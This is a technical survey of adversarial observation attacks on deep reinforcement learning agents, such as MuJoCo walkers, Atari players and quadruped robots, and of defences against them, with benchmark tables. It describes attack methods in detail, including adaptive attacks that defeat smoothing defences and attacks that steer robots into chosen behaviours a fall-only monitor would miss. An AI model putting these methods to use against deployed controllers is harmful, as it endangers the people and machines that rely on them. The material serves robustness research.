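A walking robot that pushes slightly too hard with one leg can usually correct itself on the next step. But a series of small errors that all tip the body the same way can leave it in a position where no action prevents a fall. Most of the attacks on Atari players disrupt each decision separately, so they produce such a series only by chance.

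Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) call attackers of this kind myopic in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*. As in Qiaoben and colleagues' grid example, they can miss a chance to lead the agent somewhere much worse later. An attacker that plans over the whole episode would take that chance.

Researchers have studied planning attackers mostly on walkers in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Hopper is a single jumping leg, Walker2d has two legs, HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner, Ant has four legs, and Humanoid has a roughly human body. The agents earn reward mainly for moving forward. They observe joint angles, speeds and similar readings instead of images, with 11 numbers for Hopper, 17 for Walker2d and HalfCheetah, 111 for Ant and 376 for Humanoid. The budget ε limits how much the attacker can change each rescaled reading, so a budget of 0.075 allows a change of roughly the same share of every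 reading's usual variation.

### The state-adversarial Markov decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its standard mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). An SA-MDP is an ordinary MDP plus a set B(s), for each state s, of observations that the attacker may show the agent. In the experiments, B(s) contains everything within ε of s under the maximum norm.

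The attacker is a function ν that picks one observation from the set. When the environment is in state s, the agent receives ν(s) and chooses its action with probability π(a | ν(s)). The environment then transitions from the true state s. For example, a car with a faulty GPS reading plans a route that would be safe from the reported position, but drives it from its real position and hits a wall.

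The attacker picks the worst observation for the particular policy it faces, so ordinary models of sensor noise, which give each observation a fixed probability, don't cover this case. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes it as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender first commits to a policy and the attacker, who can see the true state, then responds to it.

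Zhang and colleagues first showed that finding the worst attacker for a fixed policy is itself an MDP. From the attacker's side, the victim is simply part of the environment. The attacker's action is the false observation ŝ, its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed, and the probability of the next state is

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a)$$

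In words, the false observation determines how likely the victim is to take each action, and the action determines what happens next. Known results about MDPs therefore apply to the attacker. A worst attacker exists under the usual conditions, and it never needs to choose at random. The victim's value under this attacker, written Ṽ, satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

$$\tilde{V}(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde{V}(s')\right]$$

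The minimum over observations replaces the usual maximum over actions. The term γṼ(s′) makes the attacker plan ahead, because a mistake that loses the agent little immediate reward is still worth causing if it leads to a bad enough state. For a small problem, a program can start with Ṽ at zero and apply the equation repeatedly until the values converge.

### No policy may be best everywhere

The defender's problem is harder. An ordinary MDP with a finite number of states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is at least as good as every other policy from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues used a three-state example to prove that an SA-MDP may have no policy that is best from every starting state, and that the defender may need to randomize.

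In a simple example, the states are three rooms in a ring, and the agent can either stay or move to the next room. It earns a point each time it moves out of room 1 or stays in room 2 or 3. With γ = 0.99, an agent that always takes the right action has a value of 100 in every room. An attacker that can report any room to the agent can stop it from earning anything. The attacker reports room 2 when the agent is in room 1, so the agent stays, and reports room 1 when the agent is anywhere else, so the agent moves.

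An agent that ignores its observations and flips a coin has a value of 50 in every room, with or without the attacker. Under attack, it beats the previously perfect agent because the attacker has nothing to manipulate. An agent that always stays has a value of 100 in rooms 2 and 3 but 0 in room 1.

No policy can combine the advantages of the last two. The agent can be sure of 100 in room 2 only if it stays whatever it observes, because the attacker could show it anything. But an agent that always stays earns nothing in room 1, where the coin flipper earns 50. The designer therefore has to decide which starting states matter most. The proof covers only policies that react to only the current observation, and a policy with a memory might do better.

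### How much an attacker can take away

Although the best policy may not exist, Zhang and colleagues could limit what any given policy loses:

$$\max_s \left[V_\pi(s) - \tilde{V}(s)\right] \le C \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

$$C = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] R_{\max}$$

The left side is the largest loss in value from any starting state, where V is the value without an attack and Ṽ is the value under the worst attack. D_TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. It is 0 when the agent acts the same way on both observations and 1 when the two distributions share no actions. R_max is the largest absolute reward for a single step. The coin flipper has a distance of 0 everywhere, so the bound correctly gives a loss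 of 0.

The bound is very loose for most policies. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no agent can lose more than 100, but C is about 19,800. The bound therefore improves on that limit only if the attacker can never shift the action probabilities by more than about half a percentage point. It is more useful as a guide to training, because designers can reduce the largest possible shift without knowing the attacker.

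### A correct table that still fails

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, tested whether a perfectly accurate policy is safe from attack, as it would be if fragile networks were the whole problem. They used a grid small enough to solve exactly, with a table in place of a neural network. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a target, which ends the game, and loses 1 point whenever it enters a trap. The attacker can report the agent's position as one step up, down, left or right of the true cell.

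The agent easily reached the target when there was no attacker. Under the worst-case attacker, computed by solving the MDP described above, it repeatedly walked into a trap, and its total reward fell without limit.

For example, suppose a trap lies just to the left of cell A, and the safe route from A goes up. From cell B, just to the right of A, the best route goes left through A. When the agent is in A and the attacker reports B, the agent moves left into the trap. The table is correct for both cells, so more training wouldn't help. The agent is vulnerable because the best action differs between neighbouring cells and it treats the report as certain.

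Memory can help the agent resist the attack. An agent that remembers standing in B and moving left can work out that it is now in A, whatever the attacker reports. Against a fixed attacker, the agent's task is a partially observable MDP, a standard model in which past observations help to identify the present state. Zhang and colleagues used an existing solver for such problems and found a policy with eight memory states that almost cancelled the attack's effect. But the solver computed that policy for one particular attacker, and a new attacker could adapt to it.

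### Training the attacker

The walkers have too many possible states for an exact solution, so Zhang and colleagues trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. Its network takes the true state s and outputs a change Δ. The program clips s + Δ so that no reading differs from its true value by more than ε, and the victim, whose weights stay frozen, acts on the result. The simulator then moves the walker, and the attacker receives the victim's reward with the sign reversed. After each batch of steps, PPO updates the attacker's network.

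The attacker learns from the victim's behavior, so it doesn't need the victim's weights, but it does need many trial runs with the victim and access to the true states and rewards. Someone with a copy of a robot's controller and a good simulator could meet those conditions, but someone who can only watch the robot probably couldn't.

The researchers compared this attacker with several others, including two gradient attacks from their 2020 paper. The maximal action difference attack searches for the permitted observation that changes the victim's action the most. Robust Sarsa first trains its own estimate of the victim's Q-values, then shifts the observation so that the victim takes an action with a low value. These Q-values include the future rewards the victim would receive if the attack stopped after that action, so Robust Sarsa only partly plans ahead.

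The table gives average returns over 50 episodes for agents that trained with ordinary PPO.

| Task | ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |
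| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |

In HalfCheetah and Ant, Robust Sarsa made the body stop, while the learned attacker made it move backwards, which explains the negative returns. Planning ahead helped the attacker less in Hopper and Walker2d, probably because a single fall ends the episode there. Random noise alone reduced those two agents' returns by about a third, although it had barely affected the Atari agents.

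### Making the policy smoother

The bound suggests a defence: train the policy so that no permitted observation changes its action much. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty to the training objective, called a smoothness regularizer. For PPO, the penalty is

$$\kappa \sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_j \frac{\big(\mu_j(\hat{s}) - \mu_j(s)\big)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}$$

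Here μⱼ is the centre of the policy's bell curve for joint j, σⱼ is its width, and κ is the penalty's weight. If the worst observation shifts a joint's command by 0.1 and the width is 0.5, that joint adds 0.02 to the penalty before multiplying by κ. The same shift adds more when the curve is narrower, meaning the policy's commands vary less.

Ordinary gradient steps cannot find the worst observation if they start at the true state, because the shift in the network's output is at its minimum of zero there, so the gradient is also zero. One version of the method adds random noise to the steps. Another uses convex relaxation to calculate an upper limit on the shift, and training then lowers that limit.

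In Humanoid, the strongest of five attacks cut the return of an ordinary PPO agent from 5,271 to 884. With the regularizer and the noisy search, the return was 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the strongest one. The regularizer also improved normal walking, perhaps because it is hard to control a body with 376 readings using a policy that reacts sharply to each one. In Hopper, the return under attack rose less, from 734 to 1,403.

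Simply attacking the agent during training worked much worse. When Zhang and colleagues used an older gradient method to attack half of the training steps, the Humanoid agent scored only 234 even without an attack, which suggests that it never learned to walk. A walker that falls after a few steps collects almost no experience of walking, whereas a classifier can keep learning from altered pictures because each still has the correct label.

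The regularizer also worked with other algorithms. For DDPG, an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy, it raised the return in Ant under the strongest attack from 142 to 2,007. For DQN, the penalty applies when another action's Q-value approaches or exceeds that of the preferred action. In Pong with ε = 1/255, an ordinary DQN agent scored −21 under a ten-step PGD attack, while the regularized agent still scored a perfect 21.

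Convex relaxation can also certify a form of robustness. In the Pong runs, Zhang and colleagues proved that no perturbation within the budget could change any of the agent's actions, which guarantees the score in those runs. In Road Runner they could prove this for only 47.5% of the actions. For the walkers they could bound how far a perturbation shifts each action, but they couldn't turn those bounds into a guarantee on the return.

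Smoothness can greatly reduce performance. In HalfCheetah, the regularized agent of the 2021 paper scored 3,632 without an attack, about half of the ordinary agent's 7,117. It still scored 3,028 under the learned attacker, so it was robust but slow. Raising the penalty doesn't solve the problem. In Hopper, the largest weight tested cut the unattacked return to 1,436. A policy that must react quickly to a real loss of balance can't ignore every small change in its readings.

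### Training against a learning attacker

Judging from the gridworld, a robust agent also seems to need experience with an attacker that plans. Zhang and colleagues therefore proposed alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) in 2021. ATLA freezes the attacker and updates the agent on observations the attacker has altered, then freezes the agent and updates the attacker. It repeats these two steps until training ends. Because both start untrained, the attacker becomes stronger as the agent does, instead of overwhelming it from the beginning.

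Some versions gave the agent an LSTM, a network that carries memory from one step to the next. The table shows the lowest average return under six types of attack, including those by learned attackers. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Regularizer | ATLA, no memory | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and regularizer |
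|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |

Without a memory, ATLA did worse than the regularizer in all four tasks. (The paper's text says it did better in Hopper and Walker2d, but its own figures show the opposite.) Adding a memory improved ATLA's results in every task. But memory without ATLA was not enough, as an ordinary PPO agent with an LSTM fell to −886 in HalfCheetah.

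Combining ATLA, memory and the regularizer produced the most robust agent in every environment, which supports the view that the network and the policy have separate weaknesses. Adding the regularizer to ATLA with memory helped most in Ant, which has the most readings to smooth. Without an attack, the combined method scored higher than the regularizer alone in HalfCheetah (6,157 against 3,632) and Ant (5,359 against 4,292), but lower in Hopper (3,291 against 3,705) and Walker2d (3,842 against 4,487).

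A simulator provides the true states, so an agent trained in one can learn from them or only from the altered ones. Zhang and colleagues found that using the true states to train the agent's policy and advantage estimates made it perform worse. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* uses them only to compute the targets for its Q-values, while the agent acts on attacked observations. Its method also requires the designer to know ε, or an upper limit on it, during training. The regularizer and ATLA similarly prepare an agent for a chosen set of perturbations, but an attacker may use others.

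### A faster search for the worst attack

A learned attacker may not do the most damage possible, particularly when the observation is large. In Ant, the attacker must choose 111 numbers at every step, and in an Atari game it must choose a change for every pixel. When Sun and colleagues trained the 2021 attacker against a DQN agent playing Pong, the agent's score fell only from 21 to 20.

PA-AD reduces the search by using the fact that a false observation matters only through the action it causes. A director, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how the victim's action should change. An actor, here a gradient calculation rather than a policy, then finds the permitted observation that pushes the victim's action furthest in that direction. In Pong, the director only has to pick one of the game's few actions, and the actor calculates the pixels.

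If shifting the victim's action probabilities in one state lowers the return, shifting them further in the same direction doesn't raise it again, as long as the policy elsewhere stays the same. Sun and colleagues proved that some most damaging attacker always lies at the edge of what the budget allows, so the director needs to learn only the direction of the shift. However, the actor needs the victim's weights.

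At ε = 0.0002, PA-AD lowered the DQN agent's Pong score to −21, while a single-step gradient attack lowered it to −10. This budget is a fifth of the one Huang and colleagues used in 2017. It is also only about a twentieth of one brightness level in an ordinary image, so rounding pixels to whole levels would erase the attack. Against ordinary PPO walkers, PA-AD lowered the return in Ant to −2,580, compared with −872 for the earlier learned attacker, but it did less damage than that attacker in HalfCheetah (−356 against −660). The proof guarantees that the best possible director does the most damage any attacker can, but training may not find that director.

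PA-AD revealed the most when tested on agents that had seemed robust. The table compares it with the 2021 attacker on three kinds of defended agent. PA-ATLA is alternating training that uses PA-AD as the attacker.

| Task | Regularizer: 2021 attacker | Regularizer: PA-AD | Full ATLA: 2021 attacker | Full ATLA: PA-AD | PA-ATLA: 2021 attacker | PA-ATLA: PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
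| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 3,765 | 220 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

In Ant, an agent that scored 3,765 points under the 2021 attacker scored only 220 under PA-AD with the same budget. The agent had looked more robust than it was because earlier tests did not include a strong enough attacker. PA-ATLA agents resisted PA-AD much better, but the Hopper agent did worse against the 2021 attacker than against the attacker it had trained with. A good result against the training attacker is therefore weak evidence of general robustness.

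### Making the victim do something in particular

The outcome with the lowest return isn't always the worst one. A robot might earn points by collecting coins in a room that also contains a bomb. An attacker that minimizes the return may just keep the robot away from the coins. If the reward doesn't depend on the bomb, that attacker has no reason to steer the robot into it.

Bai, Liu and colleagues, in *RAT*, presented at the AAAI conference in 2025, trained attackers to produce a chosen behaviour. First, they have to describe that behaviour, which is difficult to do with a formula. Their method shows pairs of short clips of movement, σ⁰ and σ¹, and asks which is closer to what the attacker wants. A reward model r̂ learns to predict the answers:

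$$P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(\sigma^0)}}{e^{\hat{r}(\sigma^0)} + e^{\hat{r}(\sigma^1)}}$$

Here r̂(σ) is the model's total reward for a clip. If two clips have totals of 2 and 1, the model gives the first a 73% chance of being preferred. An "intention policy" then learns to maximize this reward using SAC. It controls the body directly and so demonstrates the behaviour. At the same time, the attacker learns to alter the victim's observations so that the victim's actions match those of the intention policy. Another network gives more weight to the states that matter most for this match.

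Bai and colleagues tested the method on simulated robot arms that had learned tasks such as opening a window. In one set of tests, the attacker had to make each arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing the window. It succeeded in 92% to 99% of episodes across four tasks. The 2021 learned attacker succeeded in 7% to 81%, even when given the exact reward for the opposite task.

In a second set of four tasks, the attacker had to make the arm bring an object to within 5 cm of a place far from its proper target. RAT succeeded in 73% to 91% of episodes, depending on the task. On the task where RAT reached 73%, the 2021 attacker with the exact reward reached 99%. PA-AD with the exact reward succeeded in at most 4.5% of episodes, although it was the strongest attack on most of the walkers. Which attacker is strongest evidently depends on the task and the goal.

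Most of RAT's advantage comes from having a demonstration to copy. Without the intention policy, success at one drawer task fell from 99% to 22%, and at one faucet task from 84% to 0%. Removing the weighting of states made little difference in the faucet tasks. A computer program that never made mistakes supplied the preferences, so the tests don't show how well the method would work with human judges.

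Bai and colleagues also attacked walkers controlled by Decision Transformers, networks that learn from recorded runs instead of by trial and error. They made HalfCheetah run backwards and do a kind of push-up, and made a two-legged walker balance on one foot. A monitor that detects only falls would miss the balancing attack. The researchers showed these behaviours in pictures but gave no success rates.

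### Choosing which readings to disturb, and when

An attacker can also spread its perturbations unevenly. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025; not the group behind the SA-MDP) demonstrated this with a simulated four-wheeled robot. Disturbing all of the robot's readings equally caused small detours, but the robot still reached its goal. Concentrating the same perturbation budget on the readings from the front drove it into hazards.

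The STAR attack uses the gradient of the victim's network to set the direction of each change, as in FGSM. A second network takes in the current state and selects which readings receive most of the budget. It learns through reinforcement learning to lower the victim's return over the episode. The attack requires access to the victim's weights.

The researchers tested STAR on simulations of two commercial four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal. The learned perturbations concentrated on the body's orientation and the front legs, and they rose and fell in a regular rhythm that may follow the gait. With ε = 0.1, STAR cut ANYmal's average reward per step from 1.141 to 0.714, or by 37%, compared with 31% for the best gradient attack and 1% for random noise. (The paper's own percentages are higher because it divides ANYmal's losses by Aliengo's normal reward.)

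Without an attack, ANYmal fell about once every 40 seconds of walking, or 4,000 control steps. Under STAR it fell about once every 1.3 seconds, and under the best gradient attack about once every 1.6. Choosing the readings therefore helped, but a simple gradient attack was already enough to bring the robot down. Zhang and colleagues compared STAR only with gradient attacks and random noise, so it's unclear whether STAR would beat a learned attacker such as PA-AD.

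### Attacks that leave the task possible

Stronger attackers are better for testing an agent, but not always for training it. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. In an open field, an attacker can hide almost all of the agent's observations and the agent can still recover. The same attack makes crossing the bridge practically impossible, however long the agent trains, and if every attempt fails, the agent gets no signal about how to improve. A weaker attack would let the agent cross but would teach it little in the field.

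Schott and colleagues therefore adjust the attack's strength to the situation. An attack ξ is α-reward-preserving for a state and action if

$$Q_{\xi} \ge Q_{\text{worst}} + \alpha\,(Q_{\text{normal}} - Q_{\text{worst}})$$

Q_normal is the best return achievable without an attack, Q_worst is the best under the worst permitted attack, and Q_ξ is the best under ξ. Each assumes an agent that has fully adapted to the conditions. If Q_normal is 100 and Q_worst is 20, then α = 0.3 requires that the agent can still achieve a return of at least 44 under the attack. A smaller α allows stronger attacks, so training gives more weight to the worst case.

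This rule allows strong attacks in the field and only weak ones on the bridge. The agent can still learn to take a safer route if one exists and improves its worst-case return enough to outweigh the loss in normal return. In a small gridworld where the attacker altered the results of moves instead of the observations, a standard worst-case planning method avoided the path to the goal altogether, while the version with α = 0.3 reached the goal.

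For neural-network agents, the exact values are unknown, so a critic learns to estimate the return for each attack strength, and the program uses those estimates to set the strength. With intermediate values of α, Schott and colleagues trained agents that withstood a wider range of attack strengths than agents trained with a fixed or random strength, and that still performed well without an attack. However, the guarantee is only approximate, because if the critic overestimates the return the agent can still achieve on the bridge, the program will allow an attack that makes the crossing impossible.

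## Testing the defences against altered observations

The smoothness regularizer, ATLA and the method of Schott and colleagues all change how an agent trains. Someone who already has a trained agent may prefer to keep it unchanged and clean up each observation before the policy receives it. Such defences need little computation and work with any policy, but most researchers test them with their own code, attacks and budgets, which makes the results hard to compare. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests all these defences under the same conditions.

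### Six agents and 192 combinations

Mohan and colleagues trained DQN, PPO and SAC agents on two simulated tasks. In LunarLander, the agent fires engines to land a spacecraft and observes eight numbers, such as the spacecraft's position, speed and tilt. In the highway task, the agent drives through traffic and observes 25 numbers describing the positions and speeds of vehicles.

The researchers tested each agent under four conditions: no attack, FGSM, PGD, and JSMA, which changes only the two most influential readings at a time. They combined each condition with no defence and with each of seven defences, giving 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 combinations. They ran 120 episodes of each combination at each budget (0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05), for a total of 115,200 episodes.

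The score for a combination is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area the agent would have if it always earned its unattacked return. A score of 1.0 means unattacked performance, and a negative score means the average return was negative. If the curve is drawn with straight lines between the five budgets, the return at the largest budget contributes only a quarter of the score, so an agent that scores 0.6 may do much worse than that under the strongest attack.

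The table shows three of the agent-attack pairs with six of the defences. The published results omit the seventh, which clips readings to a fixed range.

| Defence | What it does to the observation | DQN, LunarLander, FGSM | SAC, LunarLander, PGD | SAC, highway, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.793 | 0.590 | 1.004 |
| Temporal smoothing | Averages the last three | 0.805 | 0.752 | 0.530 |
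| Median smoothing | Takes the median of the last five | 0.794 | 0.656 | 0.546 |
| Gaussian noise | Adds noise with a spread of 0.01 | 0.728 | 0.556 | 1.003 |
| Feature squeezing | Rounds each reading to one of 16 levels | 0.547 | 0.346 | 0.979 |
| Outlier clipping | Pulls in readings far from recent ones | −0.453 | −0.846 | 0.302 |
| Attack detector | Replaces suspicious observations with an earlier one | −2.018 | −0.634 | 0.170 |

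The detector's scores for DQN on LunarLander were −2.018 under FGSM, −2.019 under PGD and −2.027 under JSMA. Since the choice of attack made almost no difference, the damage must come from the detector itself. If the detector mistakes a real change for an attack, the agent acts on an old observation while the spacecraft keeps falling.

Temporal smoothing did best on LunarLander, where it recovered about two fifths of what SAC had lost under PGD. Averaging works when the perturbations change from step to step and partly cancel out. But if a reading changes steadily, the average of the last three values is one step out of date. This delay probably explains why smoothing nearly halved SAC's score on the highway, where the attacks did no harm. Mohan and colleagues describe temporal smoothing as consistently strong, which is not true for SAC.

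Feature squeezing comes from image classification, where rounding a pixel's brightness loses little information. Rounding a reading that runs from −1 to 1 to 16 levels, spaced 0.133 apart, can move it by up to 0.067, which is more than the largest attack in the benchmark.

### Weak points in the benchmark

Some of the scores are poor measures of robustness. The PPO agent for LunarLander never averaged more than 122.5 points over 200 training episodes, compared with 273.4 for DQN and 286.0 for SAC. Its scores under attack ranged from 1.282 to 1.471, as if the attacks had helped it. Mohan and colleagues warn that this agent is close to a random one, so a small disturbance can improve its play by luck. Dividing by its low normal return also exaggerates every change, which is how outlier clipping produced a score of −16.6.

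The highway PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack and with every defence, including those that severely reduced SAC's score. An agent that takes the same action whatever it observes would also get this result, because the benchmark repeats the same random seeds.

PGD did less harm to DQN than FGSM did in both tasks, although it should usually be the stronger attack. The step size may be the reason. The benchmark's PGD takes ten steps of ε/10, so it moves a reading by the full ε only if that reading's gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the sign differs on three of the ten steps, the reading moves by only 0.4ε, whereas FGSM always moves it by the full ε.

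The budgets also differ between agents, because ε limits the change to each reading for discrete controls but the Euclidean size of the whole change for continuous controls, as with SAC. At the largest budget, an attack that changes all 25 highway readings equally can therefore shift each by at most 0.01, so SAC's apparent immunity there may partly reflect weaker attacks. On LunarLander, SAC lost more than DQN under PGD despite its tighter limit.

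### Attackers that know about the defence

The most serious gap is that every attack in the benchmark calculates its perturbation from the policy alone, without accounting for the defence that then processes the altered observation. An adaptive attack accounts for the defence, which is realistic if the attacker can obtain the whole controller or experiment with it.

Temporal smoothing is less effective against an attacker who knows about it. If an attacker shifts a reading by +0.05, −0.05 and +0.05 on three successive steps, the average shifts by only 0.017. An attacker who knows about the averaging can keep the shift at +0.05, which shifts the average by the full 0.05. With feature squeezing, the attacker can look for a reading halfway between two levels, where a change of 0.001 makes the rounded value jump by 0.133. The attacker can also trigger a false alarm in the detector when an old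 observation is especially misleading.

Defences for image classifiers have a poor record against attackers that adapt to them. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 recently published defences. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) cite this result in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* as a reason to build defences on provable bounds instead. The benchmark's figure of 0.752 for temporal smoothing applies only to an attacker that does not adapt.

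### Choosing the action with the best worst case

*Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* measures the effect of adaptation on an agent that tracks where it might be. The method under test, pessimistic Q-learning, keeps a set M of all the true states that fit the observations and actions so far. It then picks the action

$$a = \arg\max_{a} \min_{m \in M} Q(m,a)$$

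A pessimistic agent finds the lowest value each action could have in any of the states it could be in, and takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose that moving left is worth 9 in cell B but −10 in cell A, which is next to a trap, while moving up is worth 6 in either cell. If the observation reports cell B, an ordinary agent moves left, but a pessimistic agent that could be in either cell moves up because moving left could be worth −10.

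The main test used a five-by-five grid where gold earned the agent 10 points, a bomb lost it 10 and each move lost it 1. Attackers could report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The pessimistic agent averaged −159 points against attackers trained to beat its decision rule, and −435 against new attackers that could also observe the set M. An ordinary agent averaged −612 against attackers trained to beat it, so pessimism still helped, but the new attackers removed more than half of its apparent advantage.

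The agent also did badly when nobody attacked it. It averaged −687, compared with 7 for the ordinary agent, and about 70% of its episodes ran to the limit of 1,000 steps. Its set usually still held three or four cells, which made the agent too cautious near the bomb to reach the gold. In a continuous version of the grid, where the budget was smaller relative to the map, it scored only slightly lower than the ordinary agent without an attack (3.7 against 4.1) and still scored much higher under a search for harmful observations (2.0 against −20.8).

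Most of the protection came from the decision rule rather than from pessimistic training. On CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, an ordinary agent using the rule without retraining kept a perfect score of 500 under random noise, compared with 291 using the usual rule. But the rule relied on an exact model of the cart's motion in this experiment. For the trained version, each decision took about 34 times as long, or 1.14 milliseconds.

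### Keeping action values apart during training

RADIAL, the method of Oikarinen and colleagues, adds no such overhead after training. It trains the network so that no permitted perturbation can make a much worse action look best. To do this, it uses interval bound propagation to calculate how far each Q-value could move.

The calculation replaces each input with the range of values it could take. Suppose one unit of the network computes 2x₁ − 3x₂, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest possible output is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1, and its highest is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9. The program passes this range to the next layer and repeats the calculation until it has a range for every Q-value. The true range may be narrower, because the inputs that produce different units' extreme outputs may not occur together, but it can't be wider.

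For DQN, RADIAL adds the following loss to the ordinary one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{y} D_y \max\left(0,\ \overline{Q}(s,y) - \underline{Q}(s,a) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_y\right)\right]$$

Here a is the action the agent took and y is an alternative. The bars above and below Q mark the top and bottom of its range, and D_y is how much better a is than y without an attack, or zero if it isn't better. For example, if a is worth 5 and could fall to 4.2, while y is worth 3 and could rise to 3.9, then D_y is 2. The two ranges don't overlap, but the loss penalises any gap smaller than 1. The gap here is 0.3, which is 0.7 too small, so this pair adds 2 × 0.7 = 1.4. Multiplying by D_y ensures that confusing two almost equally good actions adds little to the loss.

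For PPO, the method trains the policy as if each good action had the lowest probability a perturbation could give it and each bad action had the highest.

Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Atari agents with a budget of 1/255, or one brightness level, and tested them with ten-step PGD attacks at up to five times that budget. The table gives average scores over 20 games.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
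|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | Ordinary DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank Heist | Smoothness regularizer | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| Bank Heist | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| Road Runner | Ordinary DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road Runner | Smoothness regularizer | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| Road Runner | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

PGD doesn't plan ahead, so the researchers added a measure called greedy worst-case reward. At each step, it uses the ranges to list every action an attacker might be able to cause, then makes the agent take the one the agent rates lowest. An ordinary A3C agent scored a perfect 21 on Pong under PGD at 1/255 but −21 by this measure. The true worst case probably lies between the two, since the ranges overstate what an attacker can do to an ordinary network. RADIAL's DQN agent scored 21 on both tests.

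### Thousands of attackers per agent

RADIAL treats every step separately, so it doesn't distinguish between a mistake the agent can correct and one that leads to a fall later. Worst-case-aware training, which Liang, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2022 as WocaR-RL, does. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, describe how it trains an extra network to estimate the return under attack, using the target

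$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', \hat{a})$$

The set A_adv contains the actions that a permitted perturbation could cause in the next state s′. This target uses the value of the worst of these actions, rather than the value of the best action as in DQN. The policy therefore learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value, without anyone having to train an attacker.

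Andam and colleagues compared this method with RADIAL, the regularizer, two forms of alternating training and their own method, Advis. Advis uses the agent's recorded runs to estimate its return under attack, giving more weight to runs that a worst-case attack would make more likely. The researchers tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier work had used 30 to 216. The table shows each agent's return without an attack, then its return under the most damaging attacker.

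| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularizer | 4,903 → 3,796 | 3,555 → 1,129 | 6,129 → 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 → 4,028 | 3,487 → 859 | 3,114 → 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 → 343 | 3,261 → 869 | 6,132 → 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 → 1,934 | 3,106 → 615 | 5,781 → 1,624 |
| Worst-case-aware | 5,666 → −89 | 3,317 → 596 | 6,403 → 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 → 4,111 | 2,600 → 1,569 | 4,627 → 2,155 |

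RADIAL lost almost none of its return in HalfCheetah but three quarters of it in Hopper. In their own paper, Oikarinen and colleagues reported a return of 3,252 for Hopper at the same budget, using the maximal action difference attack. They also trained for twice as many steps, so the stronger attackers may not explain the whole difference.

The worst-case-aware agents performed worst under attack. However, Andam and colleagues tested each method without the smoothness penalty that earlier work often added, so these figures may understate how well the full worst-case-aware method can perform. Advis, which Andam and colleagues developed themselves, performed best in all three tasks.

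The number of attackers matters because a learned attacker has its own settings, such as its learning rate. The researchers trained 432 versions of PA-AD against each of six defences and found that the strongest 5% differed greatly from one defence to another. Testing with a handful of attackers tuned against one defence can therefore make another look safe. Average return across attackers can also mislead, because the agent with the best average was not the one that avoided catastrophic failures.

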